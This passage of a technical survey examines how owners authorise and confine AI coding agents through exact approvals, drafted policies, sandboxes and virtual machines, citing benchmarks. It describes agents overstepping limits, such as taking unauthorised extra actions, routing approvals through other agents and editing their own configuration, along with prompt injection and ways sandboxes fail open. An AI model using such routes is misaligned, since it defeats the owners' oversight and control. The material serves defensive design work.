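Jing's first version compared only the digest of the request. If the request named a script to run, someone could replace the script's contents without changing that digest. Two of seven end-to-end tests of such changes ended with a decoy file deleted. After Jing made the gate and the executor check the script's bytes, none of the seven ran. In a larger set of 31 cases involving altered actions and misused approvals, adding the executor's check of the file raised the number blocked from 19 (61.3%) to 28 (90.3%).

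An approval tied to a script's exact bytes can still be dangerous if it can be reused. A script that empties a build folder may be harmless today but destroy someone's work next week, when the folder contains something else. An early version of Jing's system blocked only 77.8% of attempts to reuse an approval. Making each approval valid for a single use raised this to 100%. Both percentages come from a small number of cases, and the fix was tested on the same cases that exposed the fault.

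Single use also depends on reliable records, because the system checks the ledger to see whether an approval has been used. When two processes wrote to Jing's ledger at the same time, 9.66% of the entries disappeared, and with eight processes, 31.32% did. A lost entry could make a used approval look unused. Locking the file during each write stopped the losses but made writes about 4.5 times slower.

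Accidental failures also complicate the rule. If the network drops during an approved merge, the component may be unable to determine whether the merge happened. Asking the user again is annoying, but retrying could perform the action twice. Bindschaedler and colleagues attach an identifier derived from the approval to every attempt, so the outside service can recognise a repeat if it supports such identifiers.

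The approval also covers the policy version in force and the steps that led to the action. It can't carry over to a workflow that started under different rules or reached the same action by an unapproved route. To reduce repeated prompts, the system may reuse a past decision when the relevant circumstances match exactly, but it must write a new approval record each time. The only evidence so far comes from reconstructing such records using 271,035 traces of public code reviews, translations and writing assistance. It suggests they are practical to produce, but the tests didn't include a working approval system under attack.

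*Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agent permissions, has a formal proof of a similar property. Every protected call must match an unused permit for the same operation and arguments, issued earlier in the same task. The proof assumes that a trusted party issues the permits and that no call can avoid the check. An agent with a hundred valid permits could still send a hundred messages, so *Agenra* separately limits the number of calls.

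### What an exact approval leaves out

An approval should also specify who may use it. In *Approval Laundering*, Wang (2026) tested whether Claude Code runs the action a user approved, using harmless tasks and no attacker. In 18 of 19 runs, a subagent used an approval meant for the main agent. In all 20 runs of another test, a session used a stand-in for an approval from an earlier session. By Wang's definition, both uses exceed what the user approved, though some users may want a saved rule to work in later sessions.

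Wang then built a prototype that ties each approval to an agent, a session, a tool and an expiry time. When Wang replayed the recorded runs through the prototype, both kinds of reuse fell to zero, and it blocked every attempt in six new live runs. The prototype kept its secret key in a file that the agent's user account could read, so an agent that found the key might have been able to forge approvals.

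The prototype did much less to prevent side effects. In one test, Wang approved a single command word for word, but the project's own configuration made that command do more than its text showed. These side effects occurred in 9 of 20 runs without the prototype and 8 of 20 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. The approved text hadn't changed, so there was no mismatch to detect. *ActPlane* (2026) explains more generally that checks on tool calls cover the request but not what the process does once it starts.

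Wang's study is a single-author working draft about one product. Wang built the test projects to expose these gaps and found that summaries of earlier sessions had leaked into the runs, so the rates don't show how often the problem occurs in ordinary work. But an approval to install the missing package has the same weakness, because a digest of the install script covers only the script, not the code it downloads. The approval would have to include the package's digest as well. Even then, the approver would know only that the package hadn't changed, not that it was safe.

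Exact approvals, like permissions, can add up to something the owner would have refused. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) warns that someone can manipulate an agent into taking a series of individually harmless steps that together break a rule, so the approver has to see the earlier actions to judge the next one.

### What Jing's benchmark measured

Jing wrote 313 test cases: 54 normal tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 dangerous operations disguised to get past the checks, the 31 approval cases, and 32 cases in which part of the system was broken. Five of the disguised operations could never have run, so Jing's main measure, effective attack success, covers the other 117.

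| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded, out of 117 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | 115 | 98.3% |
| Gate that checks the command's text | 51 | 43.6% |
| Full design without the operating-system sandbox | 36 | 30.8% |
| Full design with the sandbox | 9 | 7.7% |

The sandbox stopped 27 of the 36 attacks that had got past everything else. The attack success rate was 30.8% with or without the executor's file check, so the fall from 98.3% to 7.7% is evidence for the gate and the sandbox. The evidence for checking exact bytes comes from the much smaller set of approval cases.

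The 7.7% comes from a simulation of the sandbox. Jing also ran 94 of the disguised operations against a copy of the real system, and 66 of them gave a usable test of the sandbox. Five of the 66 (7.6%) took effect. The simulation had predicted five successes among the 94 operations, but none of them was among the five that occurred, so the similar rates offer little reassurance about the simulation's accuracy. One of the real successes deleted a file outside the workspace.

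A direct comparison gives better evidence for the sandbox. Jing ran 88 operations with and without it. Of these, 45 were refused with the sandbox but executed without it, and none showed the opposite pattern.

The protection also blocked some harmless work. The simulation refused 11 of the 54 normal tasks, but Jing found that the real sandbox would have allowed five of these, which only read files. The corrected rate is 6 of 54, or 11.1%. The gate refused none of the normal tasks. The six remaining refusals happened because the gate's list of writable places was longer than the sandbox's, so the sandbox blocked work that the gate had approved. An owner could avoid some of these refusals by making the two lists match.

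Such checks can help an agent complete more of its tasks. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), fixed checks before each action did this by blocking mistakes that would have left the data in a state the agent couldn't repair.

Jing's results come from one Windows computer. Jing, the only author, designed both the system and the tests, and corrected four faults that the tests revealed. This is a sensible way to improve a system, but someone else's tests would better measure how well it resists new attacks.

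The benchmark also doesn't cover agents asking a person for wider access. In an unattended run, Jing asked the agent to perform an operation that the sandbox denied. The agent asked once for wider access, on its own initiative, and the system refused because no approval channel existed. The target stayed unchanged. With a person present, the result would have depended on that person's answer, which Jing didn't measure.

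### When agents approve one another

Separation of duties depends on the parties being independent. Jing quotes a warning from the company Kovrr that agents can approve their own requests "by routing through each other". Suppose an agent may not approve its own request for full network access, but any other agent may. The first agent can start a second one and instruct it to approve the request. The log then shows two parties, although the first agent made both decisions.

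The separation can also fail unintentionally, for instance if two agents that check each other's work each assume the other has looked carefully. The approver therefore has to be a person or system that the requester can't create, instruct or trade approvals with.

*L3M* removes much of the benefit of such a workaround. A child agent never starts with more access than its parent, so the parent gains nothing by creating a compliant child. *L3M* also reserves certain approvals for humans. Jing's gate is ordinary code, so an agent can't persuade it to make an exception, but the study doesn't cover agents that work together.

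### Telling the model to ask first

An owner needs this machinery because a model told to seek approval before anything dangerous can't be relied on to do so. Jing gave that instruction to Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra, and had each model judge 150 cases five times. Of 2,250 attempted calls, 2,249 finished and 2,164 produced a decision that Jing's software could read. In the 447 readable decisions about openly dangerous operations, the models permitted the operation 349 times (78.1%).

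Jing counts "ask" as permission in the 78.1% figure because it assumes that nobody else is there and the agent answers its own question. This may be realistic for a badly designed unattended system, but the instruction required the agent to ask. A model that asked every time would have scored 100%. GPT-6 Astra permitted every dangerous operation by this count, yet it chose to ask in 32.7% of all its calls. The 78.1% therefore shows how seldom the models refused outright, not how often they ignored the instruction.

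Jing applies the same convention to the gate, so comparing it with the models isn't obviously unfair. The three models permitted between 89.8% and 100% of the disguised cases, while the full design permitted 7.7%. But the models' rates come from 59 such cases and the full design's from 117, so the samples don't match.

*SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) counts asking as holding the action back, and its result looks like the opposite of Jing's. Across 30 combinations of models and settings, the models wrongly allowed unsafe work in 1.0% of cases and held up authorised work in 28.1%. The counting rule alone can produce a large gap. If a model refuses 20 of 100 dangerous requests, asks about 60 and executes 20, it has permitted 80% by Jing's rule and 20% by Serdar and Mertayak's. The cases also differ, since Serdar and Mertayak showed the models the evidence for each decision, while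 many of Jing's cases were deliberately disguised.

In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) also found that models can follow clear rules. When a written policy settled each case, three models scored between 97.3% and 100% on deciding whether to act or ask, and their only errors were unnecessary questions. Jing's instruction was harder to follow because the model had to decide for itself what was dangerous.

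In all these tests, models judged an action that someone else had proposed. Pochampally gave ten models the same ambiguous tasks in two forms, and every model asked the user less often when doing the work than when judging. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked 47.5% of the time when judging and 4.2% when doing the work. The version in which models did the work never mentioned permission and differed in other ways, so the study can't show what caused the difference.

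In *Says Block, Still Acts*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) offer a possible explanation based on the internal states of three open-weight models. They altered those states to make the models judge an action more harshly, then measured how much less the models preferred to take it. The effect was less than 11% of the effect of altering the states linked to the choice of action. A model can apparently recognise that it should stop with little effect on what it does next, though the experiment measured preferences between actions, not completed tasks.

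Instructions help keep agents from taking unauthorised extra actions. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Code took no such actions when the prompt stated what it was allowed to do, but did in 17.1% of matching tasks without that statement. *SNARE* (2026), which generates scenarios likely to provoke this behaviour, recorded it in 19.51% of harmless tasks. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), Qu and colleagues also saw much less of it in OpenHands, an agent framework that asks before continuing, than in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini's command-line agent. Software that asks before continuing seems to help beyond what a prompt achieves, although the products differ in other ways.

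Prompt injection is harder to handle with instructions, because planted text can override them. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) still accepts instructions for routine, low-stakes work. In the *AIRGuard* (2026) tests, putting the security policy in the prompt reduced the attack success rate from 22% to 17%. Enforcing the policy outside the model reduced it to 4%, but also lowered the study's measure of useful work from 86% to 75%.

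*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends using the model's own restraint as a first filter and leaving the final decision to an outside check. An owner should still tell the agent when to ask for approval, because an agent that proposes fewer dangerous actions leaves fewer for the check to catch. But the executor should require a valid approval even when the agent believes it doesn't need one.

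## Who writes the policy and where it is kept

Every check described so far compares an action with a policy that somebody has to write. An administrator knows what the organisation must protect, but usually writes the policy before anyone has chosen the task. The agent learns what the task requires while working on it, but by then it may also have read an outsider's instructions.

### Why a fixed policy fits badly

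The right policy depends on the request. In an example from *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an assistant should be able to send money if the user asked for a refund, but not if the user asked for a summary of their inbox. A policy written before both requests will therefore be wrong for one of them. Similarly, a policy that always allows access to the package registry gives data a way out during the many tasks that don't need the network.

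In *Contextual Agent Security*, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) measured this trade-off on a small scale. They gave an agent 20 tasks involving files and email on a Linux machine, such as removing duplicate files and emailing a list of them. The agent attempted each task five times under each of four policies.

| Policy | Tasks completed, on average | Refused inappropriate actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 of 20 | No |
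| Fixed, allowing everything except deletion | 12.2 of 20 | No |
| Fixed, forbidding all changes | 0.0 of 20 | Yes |
| Written for each task by a model | 12.0 of 20 | Yes |

The strict policy stopped every task because every task required the agent to write something. The agent completed about the same number of tasks under the permissive policy as under the tailored ones, so those policies differed in what they blocked. To test that difference, Tsai and Bagdasarian planted an email from an employee who wanted all mail about urgent security vulnerabilities forwarded. The unrestricted agent complied even when the user had only asked it to sort mail into categories. The tailored policies blocked the forwarding in every task except one, in which the user had told the agent to do whatever the urgent emails asked. One planted email is little evidence, and Tsai and Bagdasarian call their results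 preliminary, but the test shows why the right rule depends on the user's request.

### Four possible authors

| Who writes the policy | What the writer knows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An administrator, in advance | What the organisation must protect | Doesn't know the task |
| The agent, by choosing from an approved list | The task | May choose more than it needs |
| A model, from the user's request alone | What the user asked for | Can't foresee needs that appear during the work |
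| A model, by proposing changes during the run | What the work has revealed so far | Planted text can shape the proposals |

An administrator or developer can reduce the first weakness by preparing several policies. *Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025) describes CSAgent, a system in which a function can have different rules for different user intentions. Developers, or language models that help them, write these rules before the software ships. Because nobody drafts a policy at run time, an attacker has no drafting process to influence, but the developers have to anticipate users' intentions.

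Approved lists are a simpler version of the same idea. OpenAI lets administrators define named permission profiles for Codex in a managed requirements file and list the ones users may select. Codex then rejects every profile that isn't on the list, including built-in ones and any that a later version adds. In Codex the user chooses the profile, but an agent could choose from the same list without exceeding the permissions it allows, much as AgentBetta does. For the missing package, the list would need only an offline profile and one that adds access to the registry. It must not include a profile with full access, because an agent that is rewarded only for finishing its task has no reason to pick anything else.

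A list of profile names also does little to restrict access if someone can change what those profiles allow. In Codex's ordinary configuration files, a user can add folders to a profile the organisation defined by reusing its name. Administrators who want the list to be effective should therefore control the profile definitions too.

### Drafting the policy from the request alone

Tsai and Bagdasarian's system, Conseca, has a model write the policy after the user makes a request and before the agent starts work. The model's input includes the request, the documentation for the agent's tools and any context the developer trusts. It doesn't include emails, file contents or anything the agent later reads. For each tool command, the model writes whether the agent may use it, a condition on the arguments, and a reason that a person can read. Ordinary code then checks every command against the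 policy.

In the paper's example, Alice asks the agent to answer urgent work emails. The model allows sending mail only from Alice's account, only to addresses at her workplace, and only with "urgent" in the subject line. It forbids deleting mail because the task doesn't require it.

Tiffany, Tsai, Bagdasarian and colleagues defend having one model write the policy that limits another, which may look circular. They argue that the drafting model is in a much safer position than the agent because attackers can't reach it and it has one well-defined job instead of a long series of steps in which to drift. They compare it to a program that works out from its command line which privileges it needs and drops the rest before reading data from the network. Pledge and Landlock work well in this situation, where the program's author is honest and an attacker can interfere only after the restrictions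 are in place.

The comparison depends on which context the developer trusts. Tsai and Bagdasarian trusted email addresses and the names of files and folders, but noted that an address can be long enough to contain an instruction. Knowing the addresses lets the model allow one team's address instead of a whole company's. File names would be a poor choice for a coding agent if the project accepts contributions from strangers, since the strangers choose the names.

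A drafter that sees so little also makes mistakes. Some of Conseca's policies refused actions that the task didn't strictly require, such as creating an empty summary file before writing to it, and the simple test agent then got stuck. More seriously, the drafter can't know about needs that emerge only during the work. If the user writes "fix the failing test", the request doesn't mention a package, so the drafter has to guess whether to allow access to the package registry. It will sometimes allow access unnecessarily or leave the agent stuck.

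### Proposing changes during the run

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets the policy change as the agent learns more. A Progent policy is a list of rules that allow or forbid a tool under certain conditions, for example allowing Slack messages only to one recipient. Progent refuses any call that matches no rule, and rules that forbid take precedence over rules that allow. A model writes the first version of the policy from the user's request, as in Conseca.

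After a tool call, the policy model may propose a new version of the policy. It first decides, without reading the tool's output, whether an update is needed. It reads that output, which an attacker may have influenced, only after deciding that an update is needed, and then writes the proposal.

Ordinary code then compares the new policy with the old one. The update is a narrowing if the old policy already allowed every tool call that the new one allows, and Progent applies it automatically. Any other update counts as an expansion and needs approval, even if it removes ten permissions and adds only one. Progent checks this with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values satisfy a set of logical conditions. For each tool, the solver looks for arguments that the new policy would accept and the old one would refuse. If there are none for any tool, the update is a narrowing.

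Between approvals, model-written rules therefore also satisfy the subset condition from the operating-system mechanisms. Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement.

In Progent's main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from a colleague. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent mail to be sent to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes adding tools to read mail, look up the account name and send Slack messages. This expands the policy, so someone has to approve it. Once the agent has looked up the name, the model proposes limiting Slack messages to that account, and Progent accepts this restriction without approval. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If the model follows that instruction and proposes allowing outgoing email, the solver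 detects an expansion and the approver can refuse it.

The example also has a weakness between the approved expansion and the narrowing that follows, when the policy allows Slack messages to anyone. If a planted instruction had reached the agent then, the agent could have followed it and messaged anyone without making another request.

### How much the results depend on the approver

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions in the data an agent reads while doing banking, travel, Slack and office tasks. GPT-4o was both the agent and the policy model. The share of attacks that succeeded depended on how Progent handled policy updates.

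| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No Progent | 39.9% |
| First draft only, with no updates | 2.5% |
| All updates applied automatically, including expansions | 1.0% |
| A person reviews the first draft and every expansion | 0% |

The agents completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it. On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%.

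The headline figure of 1.0% comes from a configuration in which the approver accepted everything, so it isn't a test of monotonic confinement. Shi and colleagues chose this as a worst case, to represent a user who approves without thinking. The first draft of the policy alone accounts for 37.4 of the 38.9 percentage points by which the attack rate fell. Applying every update lowered the rate a little more, probably because only 6% of updates were expansions and the rest removed access. Denying all expansions lowered it slightly further. Attacks on the policy model itself, such as telling it to allow all tools, raised the success rate only marginally.

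The 0% result needs more caution because Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness, who would never allow payments to arbitrary recipients and would reject a malicious address. The paid testers in Anthropic's study fell far short of that standard. Progent makes the reviewer's job easier by rarely requiring approval and showing exactly what would change, but its evaluation doesn't show how often ordinary users would notice a bad expansion of the agent's permissions.

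*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because its guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, which people find hard to write by hand. It also warns that an update based on malicious tool output may accidentally relax the rules. The solver can prevent this if someone refuses bad expansions, but it can't show that the original policy is correct or complete, because it proves only that one policy allows no more than another. If the first draft is too broad, every later narrowing may be too broad as well.

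Some attacks need no extra access. If planted text persuades an agent to book a different legitimate hotel, the policy allows the booking. Shi and colleagues excluded such cases from their tests.

### Policies that depend on earlier steps

Sapien, from October 2026, uses policies that describe permitted sequences of tool calls, so a rule can depend on what the agent has already done. For a refund, the agent must first read the list of transactions, and may then send money only to someone on that list and in a matching amount. The drafting model can write this rule before the run, without knowing who the sender is.

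Sapien handles some later needs by leaving part of the policy unwritten at first. If the user says "do the tasks on my to-do page", the first draft allows the agent only to fetch that page. Sapien then gives the page's text to the drafting model, which writes the rest. Tiffany and colleagues argue that the user has given the page the same authority as the request, and that anyone who can edit the page could simply add a harmful task. The drafting model therefore reads outside content only where the user's request points to it, whereas Progent's policy model may read the output of any call that seems relevant. In the missing-package example, the user never told the agent to follow the test's error message, so Sapien's drafting model would probably have to anticipate the need for the registry, as Conseca's would.

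Tiffany and colleagues use a harsher evaluation than Progent's, which plants instructions and counts how often the agent obeys. They assume that an attacker already controls the agent completely, and check whether the policy allows any sequence of calls that achieves the attacker's goal. They treat any gap filled from text the attacker controls as permission for everything.

| Benchmark | Possible attacks | Blocked by Sapien | Blocked by a list of allowed tools |
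|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, four models | 949 | 93.2–95.2% | 82.7–86.8% |
| Toolathlon, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 212 | 64.6% | 32.4% |

These figures can't be compared with Progent's 1.0%, since 60% of the attacks in that study failed even without Progent. But they show how much protection remains when the model's own resistance is gone. Toolathlon has longer tasks, and Tiffany and colleagues wrote 212 attacks for it that use the same tools and data as the user's task. About 75 of these attacks remained possible. The comparison with a list of tools also doesn't show that Sapien works better than Conseca, because Conseca's policies restrict arguments as well as tools.

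Sapien reduced task completion only slightly, with agents finishing one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than with no policy. Many failures occurred because the drafter wrote the policy without having seen the data. For instance, one policy required the name "London Luxury Hotel", but the database had "London Luxury". On Toolathlon, agents using Sapien completed more tasks than those with a plain list of tools, partly because a drafter is less likely to withhold a sensitive tool when it can allow the tool only in a narrow form.

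A coding agent has to run arbitrary code to fix failing tests, and these evaluations mostly avoid that case. For Toolathlon, Tiffany and colleagues removed every agent's tool for running arbitrary Python and required Sapien to restrict which terminal commands could run. A drafted policy is more useful for a coding agent if its rules name hosts and folders, because a proxy and the kernel can enforce those rules whatever the code does.

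### Combining the layers

In practice an owner will want more than one of these authors. The administrator can set outer limits that rarely change, and a model or the agent can propose what the current task needs. Let B be the baseline access that every task gets, R the agent's request, C the ceiling and D the explicit denials. The effective access E is then

E = (B ∪ (R ∩ C)) \ D

The agent gets the baseline plus the part of its request within the ceiling (R ∩ C), minus anything someone has explicitly denied. If an approver must also agree, the approver's grant G replaces R ∩ C.

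Suppose the agent with the missing package asks for access to the registry and a file-sharing site, and the ceiling allows only the registry. The baseline grants access to the project folder, but the owner has denied access to one file of secrets inside it.

| Resource | In the baseline | Requested | Within the ceiling | Denied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project folder | Yes | No | Yes | No | Allowed |
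| Registry | No | Yes | Yes | No | Allowed |
| File-sharing site | No | Yes | No | No | Refused |
| Documentation site | No | No | Yes | No | Refused |
| File of secrets in the project | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Refused |

The agent can install the package but can't reach the file-sharing site, whatever its reason for asking. The documentation site stays closed because a ceiling limits what the agent can obtain but grants nothing. The harness should tell the agent which part of its request was refused, as Progent and Sapien do. Otherwise the agent may mistake the refusal for a network fault and keep trying.

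It is safer to subtract denials after adding the agent's request to the baseline, because in the reverse order an agent could regain access to the file of secrets by asking for it. Codex's network rules follow the safer order, so a denied host stays blocked even if another rule allows it. In its file rules, however, the more specific entry takes precedence, so a rule can allow writing to a subfolder of a folder that a broader rule denies. This is convenient for a person who writes both rules deliberately, but if someone else can add entries, they could override the denial with a more specific rule.

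*Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, by NVIDIA's AI red team, recommends a similar arrangement in four tiers. The first is a company-wide deny list that users can't override through their settings or by manual approval. The second lets the agent read and write in its workspace, except for configuration files, and the third allows specific operations on an approved list. The fourth blocks everything else unless the user approves the individual case. The ceiling is therefore everything the company hasn't denied, so the request for the file-sharing site would reach the user unless the company had put that site on its deny list. A ceiling that lists what is allowed would block the site even if nobody at the company had heard of it.

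In GitLab, the owner of a group of projects sets a baseline of allowed and denied domains for agents that run in automated jobs. GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* describes two modes that administrators can choose between. In flexible mode, projects can add their own allowed domains to the baseline. In strict mode, GitLab ignores those additions but still accepts further denials, so a project can only tighten the group's settings. GitLab's *Agent tool governance* describes the same principle for tools, where a project's rule must be at least as strict as the group's.

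Neither network mode lets a project choose from a short list that the group has approved in advance. An owner who wants only some projects to reach a registry must allow it for all of them or trust each project with its own list. GitLab also provides a set of more than 100 recommended domains. It includes the main package registries, but also GitHub's site for sharing snippets and the storage services of Amazon and Google, where anyone with an account can upload files. Turning on the set to install one package would let the agent reach sites much like the file-sharing site in the example. GitLab leaves the set off by default and warns that data could leak through it.

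### Protecting the written policy

All of this fails if the agent can edit the file that holds B, C or D. Codex's built-in workspace profile makes its settings folder read-only, as mentioned earlier, and also protects the project's .git folder. A profile that extends the built-in one keeps these protections unless its author overrides them, so OpenAI recommends extending it rather than starting from scratch. OpenAI's sample profile also makes .devcontainer read-only, which prevents an agent from rewriting the container settings and firewall script for its next run.

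An older sandbox setting can override a newer one without any attack. Codex has two systems for sandbox settings, and if any configuration file it loads contains a setting from the older system, Codex uses that system and ignores the default permission profile. A managed list of approved profiles prevents this by making Codex use profiles, so administrators who rely on profiles have a good reason to set up such a list.

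In Docker Agent, Docker's program for running agents, whether an agent can change a settings file depends on where the file is kept. Docker's *Sandbox Mode* explains that a local sandbox is a virtual machine that can read and change files in the user's working directory. Docker Agent's own configuration directory is read-only in the sandbox, as are the copies of skills and instructions it prepares for the agent. The folder containing the file that defines the agent is also read-only if that file is outside the working directory, but a definition file inside the working directory stays writable.

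The exception matters because the file can list hosts that the agent may reach, which Docker Agent adds to the ones it works out for itself and the ones the user has saved. The file can also specify whether the agent runs in a sandbox by default. An agent that edits it could therefore change its own limits for the next run. Docker Agent prints the resulting list of hosts before it starts, which gives an attentive user a chance to notice a change, but keeping the file outside the working directory is more reliable. In Docker's cloud mode, the hosts in this file don't carry over, and the owner sets network access in a separate cloud policy or package of settings.

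NVIDIA's advice does not allow this exception. It recommends that sandboxes block an agent's writes to all agent configuration files, including those in the workspace, without giving the user a prompt to approve them. Only a person editing a file directly should be able to change it. NVIDIA is concerned about more than the sandbox policy. Hooks and the start-up commands for MCP servers often run outside the sandbox, and instruction files can shape an agent's behaviour long after an attacker has changed them. If the files are in a shared repository, the change reaches everyone who copies the repository.

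This rule is inconvenient because developers often want an agent to help write its instruction files. The agent could still draft the new text in an ordinary file for the user to copy into place. That takes more effort than clicking "approve", but the effort is useful when so many people approve prompts without reading them. NVIDIA's rule also doesn't cover every file that matters. OpenAI warns that build steps, package-manager hooks and shell start-up files are sensitive too, because other tools may later run them outside the sandbox.

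GitLab lets projects keep their settings in the repository but reads the settings file only from the default branch, the main version of the project's code. An agent can edit the file on a working branch, but the edit has no effect until someone merges it. The edit is therefore a request to widen the sandbox, and the person who reviews the merge is the approver. GitLab's *Project-level Network Access Control for Remote Flows* relies on branch protection and merge approval to guard the file. An agent with a login that can merge without review can bypass this protection.

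The reviewer has to check both the list of domains and any setup script in the same file. GitLab runs this script before the sandbox starts, and the script can read the access tokens of whoever triggered the flow. Anyone who can change the file can therefore affect what runs with another user's credentials. GitLab advises projects to keep the script short and to require a security reviewer's approval for any change to the file.

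### When the sandbox can't start

A well-protected policy has no effect if the sandbox that should enforce it isn't running. GitLab's sandbox uses Anthropic's sandbox runtime, which must be in the container image and needs permission to create isolated views of users and files. If either is missing, GitLab by default prints a warning in the job's log and runs the flow without enforcing the domain lists and file limits. The flow may finish normally, so someone who looks only at the result will not notice that it ran without protection.

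Claude Code also fails open by default, as described earlier. Codex is stricter about policies it can't enforce. On macOS it refuses to run the command, and on Linux and Windows it rejects combinations of file rules that the available mechanism can't handle. But on Windows it can fall back to a mode with weaker network isolation.

Docker Agent has a milder form of the problem. It normally looks up which hosts it needs to install the agent's tools and allows access only to those. If a lookup fails, it allows a broader standard set so that the run can continue, and reports this in its summary. The sandbox stays in place, but a fault in an outside service can widen the agent's access without a request.

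Failing open lets flows run without a sandbox when a runner has the wrong settings. Many of those flows would do no harm, but the owner chose the domain lists for the ones that might, and they lose their limits too. Since version 19.6, GitLab has let the owner of a top-level group forbid unprotected runs, and administrators of self-managed installations can do the same. With this requirement on, a flow whose sandbox can't start fails with an error. The group owner's requirement covers every project in the group, and no project can turn it off in its own settings file.

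GitLab checks the requirement by looking for the sandbox program by name inside the job, which leaves a gap. A project that supplies its own container image or setup script also controls which program has that name, so the check can succeed even when nothing isolates the flow. GitLab says it can't guarantee isolation for such projects and suggests restricting outbound traffic with a firewall on the machine that hosts the runner, where the limit applies whatever the project's image contains.

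## Enforcing the limits from outside the agent

GitLab's suggested firewall keeps working even if a project replaces the sandbox program, because nothing inside the job can change the machine it runs on. Docker, which offers sandboxes for agents, says more generally that guardrails matter only when they're "enforced outside the agent, not by it". Owners can set that boundary in several places, and each choice leaves something different unconfined.

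### What the enforcing component needs

Limits on an agent hold without its cooperation if nothing the model outputs can cause an effect outside the effective access that the owner's policy allows. This must be true even if an attacker chooses every word the model writes, as Tiffany and colleagues assumed when they tested Sapien. It requires that every path from the model's output to an effect pass through an enforcement point, and that no output can change the enforcement point or the allowed access. The network settings in Codex's first Windows prototype failed the first requirement because programs could bypass them. An editable settings file fails the second because the agent can expand its own allowed access.

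Brooker (2026), an engineer at Amazon Web Services, argues in *Agent Safety is a Box* for a deterministic layer of control around the agent. Training and careful prompting make an agent more likely to succeed. But agents are useful because they find their own way around problems, and that flexibility makes their behaviour hard to limit from the inside. If ordinary code outside the agent rejects any refund above the purchase price and any second refund on the same order, the owner can work out the largest possible loss from refunds without considering prompt injection.

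This calculation is valid only if the agent can't bypass the code. One way to ensure that is to put the check in something every program has to use, such as the kernel. Another is to remove every other route. In Brooker's cloud design, the agent gets its tools through a gateway, and network rules stop it from sending packets anywhere else.

AWS's Trusted Remote Execution, or Rex, runs scripts written in Rhai, a small language with no built-in access to the operating system, according to Help Net Security's *AWS open sources Trusted Remote Execution to control what AI agents touch* (2026). A script can open a file or a connection only by calling Rex's library, which checks the operation against the policy before making the system call. If the policy forbids it, the script gets an error that the agent can read. Rex suits jobs such as reading logs and restarting services. But a coding agent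 mostly runs existing package managers and test programs, which call the kernel themselves, so its sandbox has to work at a lower level.

### Operating-system rules around each command

Codex's sandbox works at that level. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex runs commands on the user's own machine with file and network limits on macOS, Linux and Windows. Such a boundary can take a lot of work to build. Windows, for example, had no ready-made equivalent of Seatbelt or bubblewrap, so OpenAI had to assemble one.

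An administrator first approves a setup program, which creates two extra Windows accounts and the firewall rules for the offline one. To run a command from the model, the harness starts a small helper program under one of these accounts. The helper creates a restricted token, a record that tells Windows what a process may do, and starts the command with it. Windows then checks every attempted write twice and allows it only if the account has permission and at least one identity on the token's restricted list does too. Landlock similarly requires every layer to allow an action. The restricted list includes an identity that exists only for the sandbox, and setup gives it write access to the workspace and any other folders the user has listed.

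Wiesen needed separate accounts because a Windows firewall rule can't match the sandbox's extra identity. A rule against Python would also have blocked the developer's own Python programs, and a rule against the developer's account would have blocked everything the developer ran. He also rejected a Windows feature that labels each file with the trust level a program needs to write to it. Marking the workspace as low-trust would have let every low-trust program on the computer write there.

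When the agent tries to install the missing package offline, the package manager and any scripts it starts run under the offline account. The firewall blocks their connections, regardless of which program makes them or what the model intended.

The harness runs as the real user, outside these limits, so the sandbox doesn't restrict what a flaw in the harness could do. The sandbox also leaves reading largely open by design. Windows normally keeps one account out of another's profile folder, but Codex's setup gives the sandbox accounts access to the developer's. MCP servers also run outside the command sandbox, but Codex has a separate command that runs other programs inside it, and Bolin uses an MCP server as the example.

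### The whole agent in a virtual machine

Docker Sandboxes puts the harness, the agent's commands and everything they install in a microVM, a small virtual machine. The agent has full control inside it, including administrator rights. It could rewrite its own harness or remove its approval prompts, but neither would give it more access to the host side, which is everything outside the virtual machine. The owner therefore doesn't have to trust the harness to contain the agent. Approval prompts inside the virtual machine are unreliable because the agent can remove them, so approvals that protect anything on the host side should take place on the host side.

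Any containers the agent starts also stay inside the virtual machine's boundary, because each sandbox has its own Docker Engine, the service that creates containers, with no connection to the host's.

Once the network policy allows the registry, the agent can install the missing package without further permission. If the package is malicious, its install script gets administrator rights over the virtual machine but not over the developer's computer. Installed software survives a restart, so a malicious package stays until someone removes it or deletes the sandbox.

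The agent can still affect the host through whatever the owner shares with the virtual machine. With a direct mount, it edits the project folder on the host in real time. That folder contains build scripts and Git hooks (commands that Git runs automatically), which the developer's own tools may later run outside the virtual machine. Docker warns that hook changes don't appear in Git's usual list of changes, so a developer who reviews that list could miss one. In clone mode, the agent gets a private copy of the repository and can only read the original. This is safer, but the developer has to bring the finished work back into the original repository.

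Other connections are easier to overlook. Local MCP servers run on the host with the host's permissions, and Docker tells users to treat them as trusted. If the developer's computer runs an SSH agent, a program that holds remote-login keys, Docker Sandboxes forwards a connection to it. Processes in the virtual machine can't copy the keys, but they can have the SSH agent sign with them, so they may be able to log in as the developer wherever the network policy lets them connect.

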